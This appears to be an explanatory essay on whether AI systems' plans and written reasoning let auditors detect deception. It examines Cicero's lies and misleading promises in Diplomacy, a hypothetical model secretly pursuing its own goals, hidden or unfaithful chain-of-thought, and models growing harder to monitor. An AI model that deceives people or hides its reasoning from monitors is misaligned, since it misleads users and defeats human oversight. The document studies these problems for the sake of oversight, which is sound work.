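Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is probably the closest thing to a real test of whether readable plans make deception easier to find. Each of the game's seven players commands the armies and fleets of a European power. Every turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their orders simultaneously. No agreement is binding, and lying is common. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported that Cicero had played 40 online games against 82 people, sent 5,277 messages and scored more than twice its opponents' average.

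Cicero's plans are lists of orders, such as "the army in Munich moves to Burgundy". The rules of the game fix what each order means, so an auditor doesn't have to work out what the symbols stand for. The board is visible to everyone, so faulty perception isn't a problem either. The auditor still has to examine the neural networks that help choose the plan and the language model that writes messages about it.

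### From a plan to a message

To write a message, Cicero goes through these steps:

1. It predicts what every other player will do, based on the board and on its conversations with them.
2. It picks the orders for its own units that do best against those predictions.
3. For the player it is writing to, it picks orders that this player might plausibly give and that would help Cicero most.
4. A language model receives both sets of orders, which together are called the "intent", along with the board and Cicero's conversations, and writes a message to match.
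5. Filters drop messages that look like nonsense, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's position.

When the turn ends, Cicero plays the orders in its latest intent.

The language model learned from almost 12.9 million messages in human games. Nobody had recorded what those players intended as they wrote, so the researchers trained another model to guess. The orders that each player went on to give were an unreliable guide to those intentions, because players lie and change their plans. The researchers therefore removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest from the guessing model's training data, and had it guess as though the two players had just reached agreement. A false promise of support would then usually get the label "support", which taught the language model to write messages that match the plan it is given.

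In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) checked these guesses on 194 messages they had labelled by hand. In 97% of cases, the guess contained the orders the message was about. This figure measures the quality of the training labels, not how often Cicero was honest.

How often the language model's messages fitted Cicero's plan is a better guide to honesty. Two expert players, both co-authors of the paper, judged unfiltered messages for 126 situations.

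| What the language model could see | Messages consistent with the board | Messages consistent with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% |

Even a model given neither the board state nor the plan wrote messages that fit the plan 76% of the time, presumably because many messages are too vague to contradict any plan. Giving the model both removed most of the inconsistencies, but nine of the 126 messages still didn't fit.

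The intent filter was meant to catch such messages. It used a model that predicts a player's orders from the conversation, and dropped a message if adding it to the conversation made Cicero's planned orders noticeably less likely. The researchers tuned the filter on 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 of which contradicted the intent. It caught 13 of the 20 and dropped 24% of the others. If the final version contradicted its plans as often as the early one, around 0.9% of the messages that got through would have done so, or roughly one per game.

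Another filter could make Cicero less candid even when everything it wrote was true. Brown and colleagues compare negotiation to rock-paper-scissors, in which players shouldn't announce that they are about to play rock. In sensitive situations, Cicero therefore generated eight possible messages, predicted how the recipient would react to each, and dropped the three with the worst predicted results for itself. A warning of an attack would tend to score badly because the victim would defend against it. The filter therefore withheld information and selected messages for their effect on what the recipient believed and did. An auditor who compared Cicero's messages only with its plan would miss this selection.

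### Plans that last for one message

Cicero recomputed its intents every time it sent or received a message, except that in fast games it could reuse an intent for several messages in a row if it received none in between. "I'll support you" therefore meant that Cicero would give support if the conversation ended there. A human ally would probably take it as a commitment for the rest of the turn.

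The planner also covered only the current turn. To save time, Cicero took the orders for future turns in each intent from a model that imitates human players. If Cicero promised an attack next spring, the promise might match the intent perfectly even though the planner had never considered the attack. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero didn't consider how its messages might affect its relationships over a whole game.

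In fast online games, Cicero had no single up-to-date intent, because a separate computer handled the conversation with each player and another kept the orders up to date. To avoid constant interruptions, the computer writing to England restarted only when England wrote, so its messages might not reflect what Germany had just said. Cicero could therefore promise England support after another of its computers had already planned something else.

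The final choice of orders did include a preference for keeping to what the conversation suggested. Cicero picked the orders $a$ that maximise

$$u(a) + \lambda\log\tau(a),\qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

where $u(a)$ is Cicero's expected share of the points and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human who had had the same conversations would give those orders. Suppose a human would keep a promise nine times out of ten and attack the other time. Keeping the promise then gets a bonus of $0.003 \times \ln 9 \approx 0.0066$. Cicero would break its promise if attacking raised its expected share by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The average share in a game of seven is 14.3%, so this is a weak commitment.

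### Did Cicero lie to England?

The researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and one of them, Mike Lewis, claimed that it would "never intentionally backstab" anyone. Peter Park and four co-authors disputed this in their 2023 survey *AI Deception*, which shares its main title with the later paper by Chen and colleagues. They read the records of Cicero's games and concluded that it had become "an expert liar".

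Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England thought it had France's support.

Lewis defended Cicero by saying that its messages match the moves it is planning when it sends them, but that it sometimes changes its plans later. Park and colleagues reply that a later change of plan can't explain the North Sea exchange, because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before it made its promise to England.

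That would be a strong argument about a human player, who would be unlikely to drop a plot, sincerely promise to defend the victim and then resume the plot within minutes. Cicero could do that because it made a new plan after each message and handled the two conversations separately. The order of the messages therefore doesn't prove that it planned the betrayal in advance. But this defence requires Cicero to have changed its plan twice, at convenient moments, and the published messages don't show either change.

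Even the remark that England expected France's support does not prove that the planner chose to mislead England. The language model could have produced it without such a choice, because it had access to Cicero's messages to England when it wrote to Germany and was trained on millions of messages by human players, many of whom presumably boasted about their plots.

To decide what happened, an auditor would need the intent behind the message to England:

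| What the intent said about England | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Cicero would support England | The promise was sincere and the plan changed later |
| Cicero would help Germany against England | The promise was a lie, or the language model made a mistake that the filter missed |
| Nothing relevant | The language model made a promise with no plan behind it |

If the intent was to help Germany, the auditor would also want to see the messages that Cicero didn't send. If the filter had dropped a franker message because England would have defended itself, Cicero would have selected its words for their effect on England, which is close to what Ward and colleagues' definition of intention requires. The computers' timestamps would matter too, because the message might have been based on an intent older than the latest orders.

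These logs don't appear to be public. ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, a copy of the project's code, comes with the trained models and records of Cicero's games, but its documentation doesn't mention intents in the records. The records also include only conversations with players who agreed to publication. Bakhtin and colleagues published the data behind their figures and tables, and Meta invited researchers to apply for access to data from the project. Somebody could use the public models to rerun the planner at the point when Cicero wrote to England. But the planner involves random sampling and used all of Cicero's conversations, including any missing from these records, so a rerun might not reproduce Cicero's actual plan.

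The logs wouldn't satisfy everyone, because the two sides define deception differently. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, and deliberately leave out the system's own beliefs and goals. They also count a commitment as honest only if it is sincere when made and kept afterwards. On that view, Cicero's intent when it wrote to England hardly matters.

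That seems too strict for promises in general, because people can honestly change their plans, especially if they say so while the other person still has time to react. But excusing Cicero because every message briefly matched its plan would be too lenient. An agent that may replace its plan at any time, and makes promises without warning people of this, leads them to rely on a commitment that doesn't exist. The designers know this even if nothing in the agent represents it, so they bear some of the responsibility, like the designer who hand-wrote the shop agent's misleading reply.

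### Things the planner knew nothing about

Some of Cicero's false statements didn't concern orders. During one game, its servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie that may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. Cicero's developers hadn't told players which opponent was an AI, so a human excuse was believable.

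Cicero's intents could only contain orders for armies and fleets, so they could not have included anything about a girlfriend. The planner also had no record of the outage to compare with the excuse. The language model probably wrote what a person might write in that situation. That would make the excuse closer to bullshit than to a lie by Sakama and colleagues' definitions. Brown and colleagues knew that the model made up details about its personal life, and blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", to reduce this.

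Cicero's explanations of its own behaviour had the same weakness. When it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, the Russian player asked why, and Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. This sounds like a report of the planner's prediction, but the language model didn't receive the planner's reasons, and Brown and colleagues noted that it was bad at explaining complicated moves. An auditor with the logs could check whether the planner had predicted an attack by Russia, but the Russian player couldn't.

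### Two dozen games with lie detection

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had people play 24 more games with Cicero. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero played the other powers. The human players knew they were facing an AI but had to work out which powers it controlled. They marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie.

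To compare what players said with what they did, the researchers trained a program to convert messages into orders. If a player promised an order and didn't give it at the end of the turn, the program counted a broken commitment.

| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Messages the recipient thought were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| Humans to humans | 1.5% | 7.1% |
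| Humans to Cicero | 1.2% | not applicable |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | not applicable |

Cicero broke its commitments about half as often as people did, but people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. They were little better than chance at identifying lies from other humans. They thought 162 human messages were lies and were right about only five, or 3%, when about 2% of all human messages were lies. Knowing that an AI was in the game may have made players more suspicious, and some of Cicero's messages were odd enough to look dishonest. In a test game that Brown and colleagues describe, Cicero asked Italy about moving an army to Venice and later objected to the move, and Italy pointed out that it had been Cicero's idea.

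The program's counts are also rough. Its precision was 0.51 and its recall 0.71, so nearly half of the broken commitments it reported weren't real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. If those rates applied equally to both groups, the true figures would be about 0.55% for Cicero and 1.1% for humans. But the program may have made more mistakes with one group's writing style. It also couldn't detect a false promise of an alliance, because such a promise doesn't name a specific order.

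More importantly for the dispute over the North Sea, a broken commitment isn't necessarily a lie. The program compared messages with the final orders, so it couldn't distinguish promises Cicero had planned to break from those it broke after changing its plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged 2,632 of Cicero's intents, but used them to measure persuasion. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted an order that hadn't been in its initial plan. By this measure, 8.6% of people's attempts to persuade Cicero succeeded, compared with 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people. So Cicero's plans did change during negotiations. Comparing each broken promise with Cicero's intent when it wrote the message would show how many a change of plan can explain.

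The study also gives reason to doubt that Cicero gained much from talking. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication gave a player about 0.2 extra supply centres, the territories that decide the score, while playing France instead of Russia gave 2.8. Park and colleagues write that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game that included the North Sea plot. Deception may have helped against those players, but Cicero's strength seems to have come mostly from its tactics.

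### Using the planner to find other people's lies

The explicit part of Cicero can also help to detect deception by others. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used its estimates of how good a position is to judge proposals that people made to each other. Suppose player $j$ asks player $i$ to give the orders $\hat a_i$ and promises to give $\hat a_j$ in return. Without the proposal, $i$ would have given $a_i$, and $j$ might secretly be planning $a_j$. The method calculates three quantities:

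$$\text{Bait} = u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j) - u_i(a_i,\hat a_j)$$
$$\text{Switch} = u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i,a_j)$$
$$\text{Edge} = u_j(\hat a_i,a_j) - u_j(a_i,a_j)$$

Bait is what the victim would gain if the promise is genuine, Switch is what the victim would lose if betrayed, and Edge is what the deceiver would gain if the victim goes along with the proposal. In one example, Turkey is attacking Austria, and Austria asks Italy for help holding Serbia but could use the opportunity to take Trieste from Italy. Helping looks attractive to Italy because it would gain 0.054 if Austria is sincere (Bait), but it would lose 0.102, about twice as much, if Austria betrays it (Switch). Austria would gain 0.011 if Italy agrees to help (Edge).

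A classifier combined these numbers with the text of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies, it flagged 20 messages and was right about 19. It missed the other 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal that the researchers could translate into orders. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, found more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages. Today's best models would probably do much better.

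The classifier's only false alarm in this test was a proposal from Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained from a betrayal but kept its word. The calculation shows when a player would gain from lying, which is evidence of a motive but not of an intention. An auditor could also apply it to Cicero's own promises. Because the numbers would come from the same function that Cicero used to choose its moves, they would show what it expected to gain by breaking its word.

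### Giving a BDI agent a voice

Newer systems put a language model in front of a BDI agent, which lets people talk to the agent without learning its notation. In ChatBDI, which Andrea Gatti, Viviana Mascardi and Angelo Ferrando presented in 2025, the language model translates a person's words into the kind of structured message that BDI agents send each other, and translates the agent's structured reply into ordinary language.

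A BDI agent leaves less to the language model than Cicero did, because it decides what to assert as well as what to do. Cicero's planner supplied orders, and the language model decided whether to promise, ask, flatter or explain. If the shop agent chooses to send `shipped(17)`, the auditor can compare that message with the agent's beliefs before the language model translates it.

A BDI agent also keeps its intentions from one cycle to the next unless it finishes them, they fail or a plan drops them. That makes it possible to write a rule about honest changes of mind. Suppose the shop agent promises Ana that it will send her parcel today. With $\mathcal{U}$ for "until", the rule could be

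$$\Box\big(\mathbf{A}_{shop}\,promise(ana,17) \rightarrow (\mathbf{I}_{shop}\,ship(17)\;\;\mathcal{U}\;\;(\mathbf{B}_{shop}\,shipped(17) \vee \mathbf{A}_{shop}\,retract(ana,17)))\big)$$

After making the promise, the agent has to keep the intention until it believes that the parcel has left or tells Ana that the plan has changed. Cicero couldn't follow this rule because it had no record of its promises that would stop the planner from choosing different orders. The rule would also put a Diplomacy player at a disadvantage, since withdrawing a promise of support warns the victim, while a shop has less to lose by telling a customer about a delay.

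Stable intentions aren't enough for honesty, because an agent that sticks to its plan can assert something it no longer believes, as with the shop agent that wrote a log line before replying. An honest agent should keep its promises when it recalculates its plans, but recheck its facts before asserting them.

The translator creates a further problem, because any proof about the agent covers only its structured messages. The agent may send `shipped(17)` sincerely, and the language model may write, "Good news! Your parcel has shipped and will be with you tomorrow." Nothing in the belief base supports "tomorrow". The model could also translate `label_printed(17)` as "Your parcel is on its way". AJPF would still prove that the agent asserts only what it believes, even though the message Ana received was false. The translator can also lose information from Ana's messages. If she asks whether the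 parcel has really left or only has a label, and the translator passes on just `asked(17)`, the agent never learns what she wanted to know.

The shop could avoid this by giving the agent one fixed sentence for each kind of statement. An auditor could read all the sentences in advance, but customers would get stiff replies and the agent couldn't answer unexpected questions. Alternatively, a second language model could translate each reply back into symbols and block any reply whose symbols differed from what the agent had sent. Cicero's intent filter did something similar with much weaker models and caught 13 of 20 contradictions. A modern model should catch far more, including the invented "tomorrow". It would still let through "We printed your label this morning", because that sentence translates back into exactly what the agent sent.

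## Do beliefs and plans written in plain text show what a language model is doing?

A language agent is a program that keeps its observations, beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences in files, and calls a language model whenever they need updating. The model makes the agent's decisions, unlike in ChatBDI, where it only translates and the BDI agent decides what to say.

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated village called Smallville with such agents. Each one started with a written backstory and then followed the same routine:

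1. The program described the agent's surroundings in sentences and added them to its memory file.
2. The language model scored the memories for importance and picked out those that mattered at the moment.
3. From time to time, the model drew general conclusions from the memories, for instance about the agent's relationships, and the program stored those too.
4. The model wrote a plan for the next day, which it could revise as things happened.

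One villager, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the other villagers to vote for him. By the end of the day, the whole village was discussing his chances.

### The case for readable files

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that language agents are interpretable because their stored sentences function as beliefs and desires. The program gives the model the sentences filed as beliefs and goals, the model writes a plan based on them, and the plan determines what the agent does. Anyone can therefore learn the agent's goal or plan by reading the file.

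Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that much of the model's own calculation is unreadable. But people can't read each other's neurons either, and they still explain each other's behaviour by what they believe and want. The two philosophers also expect the model's explanations to be reliable. They think that if someone asked GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, its list would match how it would change the plan in different circumstances.

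Suppose the shop rebuilds its agent this way. When Ana asks about parcel 17, the file might contain:

```
Belief   Parcel 17 has a label but has not left the warehouse.
Belief   Ana will probably take "label printed" to mean that it has left.
Goal     Keep Ana's order.
Plan     Tell Ana that we printed her label this morning.
```

For the Jason agent, a designer had to type in what customers would infer, but a language model could write this down for every customer by itself. The file is good evidence for an auditor only if the model uses these sentences to choose its actions and also writes down whatever else it uses.

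### What could happen between the files

When the two philosophers posted their argument online, one reader objected with the example of an agent whose to-do list stores the opposite of each task and reverses it when the agent reads the list. An auditor would find "Do not write a poem", and the agent would write one. The philosophers replied that the sentences don't need to have their ordinary meanings, as long as someone who knows the agent's architecture can work out what they mean. This reply answers the example, because the reversal is a line of code that an auditor can find. It is less convincing when the language model writes a sentence in one call and interprets it in the next, because no line of code states how the model will interpret it.

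The model also writes many of the beliefs. Suppose the warehouse log contains the entry "label printed 09:14, no departure scan", and the model summarises this as "Parcel 17 is on its way". If the agent then tells Ana the same thing, its message matches its belief file. To find the error, the auditor has to compare the file with the original log.

Other objections concern aims the model itself might have. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a future "GPT-10" that is asked to plan a Valentine's Day party and writes a plan that secretly serves its own goals. They consider this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to keep any long-term plot in the agent's memory file, where people could read it.

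One reader disputed both points. The model could guess that it was inside an agent if, for example, the prompt listed failed attempts at a problem and they were the ones it would have tried first. It also wouldn't need to store a plot if it could work it out again each time from the same circumstances. The first objection has become stronger since then, because developers now train models to work as agents. The second applies even to the shop, where a model with a slight tendency to protect sales could arrive at the same misleading wording for one customer after another without ever having a plot to write down.

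The philosophers suggest safeguards, such as having GPT-4 check each plan for danger, or letting the agent act only if ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. The second safeguard wouldn't help much in the shop, because ten copies with the same tendency would probably agree.

Developers can make an agent more capable by rewarding the model for good results. But English may not be the most efficient language for the agent's notes, so under this training the notes could drift into a shorthand that people can't read, or carry hidden information. To prevent this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest keeping the model's reasoning at about the level of GPT-4 and improving the memory and tools around it instead. They also expect companies, governments and consumers to prefer systems they can understand. Developers have not limited models in this way, and today's best are far more capable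 than GPT-4.

### Faithful and monitorable reasoning

The best evidence on these objections comes from chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. Like a language agent, the model writes sentences and then reads them back.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that a biased prompt could sway a model's answer without the model mentioning the bias in its reasoning. A customer can supply such a bias by writing "It's shipped by now, right?" Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't very worried by the finding, because they couldn't reproduce it with GPT-4 and assumed that nobody would give a language agent biased prompts. Arcuschin and colleagues found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) that models can also reason misleadingly without any planted bias. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes argued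 plausibly for "yes" both times, although only a fairly small share of responses were unfaithful.

Reasoning text is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that researchers can't measure faithfulness directly because they can't fully interpret the model's internal computation. Many therefore study monitorability instead, which is whether a reader can tell from the text what the model is doing, especially whether it is misbehaving. A text can leave out part of the reasoning and still be monitorable.

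### What the answer leaves out

A common test of faithfulness is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer in each case for words related to the hint.

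| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone reading the reasoning would find a trace of the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with 33% for someone reading only the answer. The share of cases with a trace only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Disclosure also tended to be more common for a professor's opinion than for information the models shouldn't have had.

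These figures are rough. A word search can miss a paraphrase or count an unrelated word, and some models may have chosen the wrong answer without using the hint. A model's written reasoning can also mention a hint without stating that it influenced the answer. Young notes that an earlier study by Anthropic found faithfulness as low as 25% for some types of hint.

A model may not need to reason to use an easy hint, so it can use one without writing about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints. It gave models maths problems that they couldn't solve, along with hints to the answers. In one hint, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser by email, and the answer to the maths problem is the brainteaser's solution plus 4. The models had to give a number instead of choosing from a list, so they were unlikely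 to guess correctly.

In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Models often didn't mention simple clues, but even then, another language model that read the reasoning could usually detect that a clue had been used. Across all clues, this detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and 96.2% of those that didn't.

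Researchers often score a monitor by multiplying these two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) does. METR's detector would score about 0.96, flipping a coin would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score 0.

One of METR's invented examples shows how reasoning can be unfaithful but monitorable. A model writes that it saw a calculation in a dream, then carries out the calculation from the clue step by step. The claim about the dream is false, but the steps show where the answer came from. However, METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them more open about doing so. Modest attempts to get them to disguise their reasoning didn't change the results much.

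### When the model needs the text

Harder clues leave clearer traces because of how language models are built. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that most models process each word in a fixed number of layers, and that results from later layers can reach earlier ones only if the model writes something down and reads it again. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the text, which acts as the model's working memory. On easier tasks, the model may still tend to write out its reasoning, but it doesn't need to.

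Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this with a puzzle in which models keep track of four letters in four boxes. Here is an example with four swaps:

| Step | Correct record | Record after an edit at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1. Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2. Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | **A B C D** |
| 3. Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | A B D C |
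| 4. Swap boxes 1 and 4 | A C D B | C B D A |

The experimenter replaces the record at step 2 with a wrong one and lets the model continue. If the model answers C B D A, it relied on the wrong record. If it answers A C D B, it must have kept track of the letters in some other way.

The largest Qwen3 models, with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), followed the edit 97–100% of the time, compared with 16–18% for the smallest, with 0.6 billion. Part of the gap arose because the smallest models often couldn't do the puzzle. But even on problems where their own steps had been right, they followed the edit only 39–44% of the time. When Xin didn't let the models write out their steps, even the capable ones did no better than chance on puzzles with four or more swaps.

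On easier tasks, the text can have little effect on a model's answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, and made it continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning. The three sets used somewhat different kinds of error, but the pattern was even stronger when all the errors were wrong numbers, which carried through to the answer in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task. Jia and Mu see a problem on hard tasks too, because errors can spread before a monitor intervenes, but this dependence on the text helps an auditor who reads the record afterwards.

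In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning on many ordinary tasks, while Xin found that larger models depended on it more for the puzzle. Both findings could be right, because a larger model can solve more problems without writing anything but may also use its written reasoning more reliably when it needs it. Xin's models are all far smaller than today's best ones, which may be able to do many more swaps internally.

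An audit of a model's written reasoning could miss a lie to Ana because the lie is so easy. A model doesn't need a page of reasoning to write "Your parcel has shipped", or to expect her to misunderstand the remark about the label. A fraud that involves several suppliers and weeks of consistent excuses would probably need written plans, so the text would be better evidence there. Korbak and colleagues warn that even then, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

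### How training changes the record

In 2025, the written reasoning of leading models looked very readable. Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning of five models on difficult problems that those models had solved correctly. The scores were 97–100% for whether a person could follow the text, and 95–99% for whether it contained all the steps a person would need to reach the answer. These scores don't show that the five models used those steps.

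Some newer models have since become harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on its model Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

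Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better initial training and some architectural changes let models solve more problems without written reasoning. Rewarding good results and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described this control as low. Penalising a model for what appears in its visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative. Pachocki and colleagues expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent, though they call their two measures imperfect.

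Training can also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and also in models whose reasoning was intact. It is unclear whether it would work as well on a capable agent that had become hard to monitor without anyone intending it.

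### A record that causes the behaviour

The Jason agent's record is better evidence than any of this text because the interpreter can act only through the stored beliefs and plans, except where a plan calls outside code. The language model in a language agent reads the stored sentences too, but it also brings everything it learned in training. It may treat a written plan as one influence among many, as Cicero's language model sometimes did when it contradicted the orders it had received. An auditor who examines or edits the two records can therefore draw different conclusions:

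| What the auditor does | Jason agent | Language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the belief about what Ana will infer | The condition of the misleading plan fails, so that plan can't run | The model may work out the same thing from Ana's question and send the same message |
| Finds nothing about cancellations in the record | The agent didn't take them into account, though its designer may have | They may have influenced the model without leaving a trace |
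| Finds a belief that contradicts the message | The agent asserted something it didn't believe | The model may have lied, or overlooked the sentence |

Editing the files is still useful. If the shop's agent stops sending the label message whenever the auditor deletes "Keep Ana's order", that goal evidently affects what it writes. If nothing changes, the auditor learns less, because the model may pursue the goal even when it isn't in the file. Probes might then help, though they have the weaknesses described earlier.

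The shop could also make the reply depend more on the record by splitting the work between two calls to the model. The first call would write the plan, and the second would write the reply using only the plan and Ana's question. Any information about Ana in the first call could then reach the second only through the plan. But a sentence can imply more than it literally states, as the critically worded loan summaries did. "Reply carefully to Ana" might be enough to produce the remark about the label. The Jason interpreter can't act on such an implication because it only matches symbols, but for the same reason it can't interpret Ana's questions.

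## Could a world model and a proof guarantee honesty?

The shop could also stop trying to read its language model. It could let the model write a reply to Ana in any way it likes, and send the reply only if a separate program proved that it wouldn't mislead her. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs that work this way. They add three parts to an AI system:

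1. A world model predicts how the system's outputs will affect the world.
2. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the outputs meet the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that they don't.

The AI system can stay a black box. This kind of proof would cover what happens to Ana, whereas the proofs about BDI agents covered an agent's choices given its beliefs.

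Dalrymple and colleagues think advanced AI needs such guarantees because testers can miss failures, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only while it lasts. They grade the options for each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | A weak option | A middling option | A strong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics |
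| Specification (0–7) | 2: plain English that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure |

A shop's world model for predicting what customers will believe could probably reach only level 1 today. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest instead modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check them all. They also single out lying as hard to specify. A rule that a chatbot must never lie requires a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which nobody has for a black box.

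### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this design since 2024. David Dalrymple, who started the programme, hoped to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. He also wanted to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through such "gatekeepers".

The programme has since changed course. In a November 2025 interview with ARIA (2025), its leadership said it had cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the abilities the team would have developed. Nora Ammann then took over from Dalrymple. Her May 2026 version of the programme's plan, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. In it, she accepts that timely international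 agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme runs until the end of 2027 and will focus first on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because engineers can often write down what secure software must never do without needing a model of what a customer believes.

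### Three ways to specify "not misled"

Suppose the shop does have a model of Ana. Parcel 17 is still in the warehouse, and $M$ is the event that she ends up believing it has left. For each possible reply $m$, the model predicts $P(M \mid m)$, the chance of $M$ if the agent sends $m$. Here are three candidate specifications:

$$\text{(A)}\quad P(M \mid m) \le 0.05$$
$$\text{(B)}\quad P(M \mid m) \le P(M \mid \text{silence}) + 0.05$$
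$$\text{(C)}\quad P(M \mid m) \le \min_{m'} P(M \mid m') + 0.05$$

The first sets a fixed limit. The second requires that a reply be hardly worse than saying nothing, and the third that it be nearly as good as the best reply available. With some invented predictions, they give these results:

| Reply | Chance that Ana is misled | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your parcel has shipped" | 90% | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
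| "We printed your label this morning" | 60% | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| No reply | 40% | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| "Your parcel hasn't left yet" | 8% | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

All three forbid the message about the printed label, which the honesty requirement for the Jason agent allowed. But A also forbids the honest reply, because some customers only skim their messages. B allows the agent to stay silent when it knows that Ana is probably wrong. It would also allow the label message to a customer who was already 90% likely to believe that the parcel had left, since the message could hardly raise that probability.

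C gives the right answers here, but it can require a lie. The buyer Ivan in Sarkadi and colleagues' program distrusted the dealer so much that it believed the opposite of what it heard. If Ana were like that, "Your parcel has shipped" would be the best way to make her realise that it hadn't, and C might forbid every other reply. The shop could add the older requirement that the agent assert only what it believes, but then the agent might have no permitted reply to such a customer.

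C also forbids some harmless silences. For example, Ana might ask about a parcel and get no useful answer because her husband ordered it as a present and asked the shop to keep it secret. All three specifications also cover only one belief, so an agent could truthfully tell Ana that her parcel hasn't left and then invent a reason for the delay. Somebody has to list the beliefs that matter, because a rule against causing any false belief would be far too strict. Almost every message leads somebody to a wrong conclusion about something.

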